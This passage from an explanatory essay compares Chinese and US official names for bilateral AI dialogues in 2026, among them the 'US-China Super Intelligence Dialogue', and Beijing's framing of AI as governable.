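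CNA's *How China is preparing for the risk of AI escaping human control* found that Chinese policymakers generally treated AI as a powerful but governable technology. The new vocabulary did not mean that Beijing shared the Americans' alarm. State newspapers attacked American calls for a slowdown as an attempt to preserve US dominance. Chen Yixin, the security minister, warned in September that advanced American models could endanger China's critical infrastructure, so his fear of very capable AI was also a fear of foreign technology.

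The word "superintelligence" came up again when Xi visited the White House in late September 2026. Yeni Safak's *China calls US AI dialogue 'important pathway' for global governance* reported that the US administration had announced a "US-China Super Intelligence Dialogue", with first talks in November. The US treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, said the talks could cover uncontrollable AI agents and the spread of cyber and biological weapons. In Xinhua's *China is willing to maintain exchanges with U.S. through inter-governmental dialogue* (2026), Guo called the dialogue an "inter-governmental dialogue on AI". China Daily's *Chinese, US teams hold dialogues on AI related issues* (2026) reported on 21 September that the two governments had already discussed AI-related issues during trade consultations.

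Guo had used almost the same name on 19 May, after Xi and Trump met in Beijing. The Straits Times' *China, US should work together to promote AI development, governance* quotes him on an "intergovernmental dialogue on artificial intelligence". Chinese officials therefore kept a title they already had rather than inventing a milder one in response to the American title, which makes this a poor parallel to the committee's preference for "more advanced AI" in 2019. The Chinese title is broad enough to include superintelligence without committing Beijing to any view of it.
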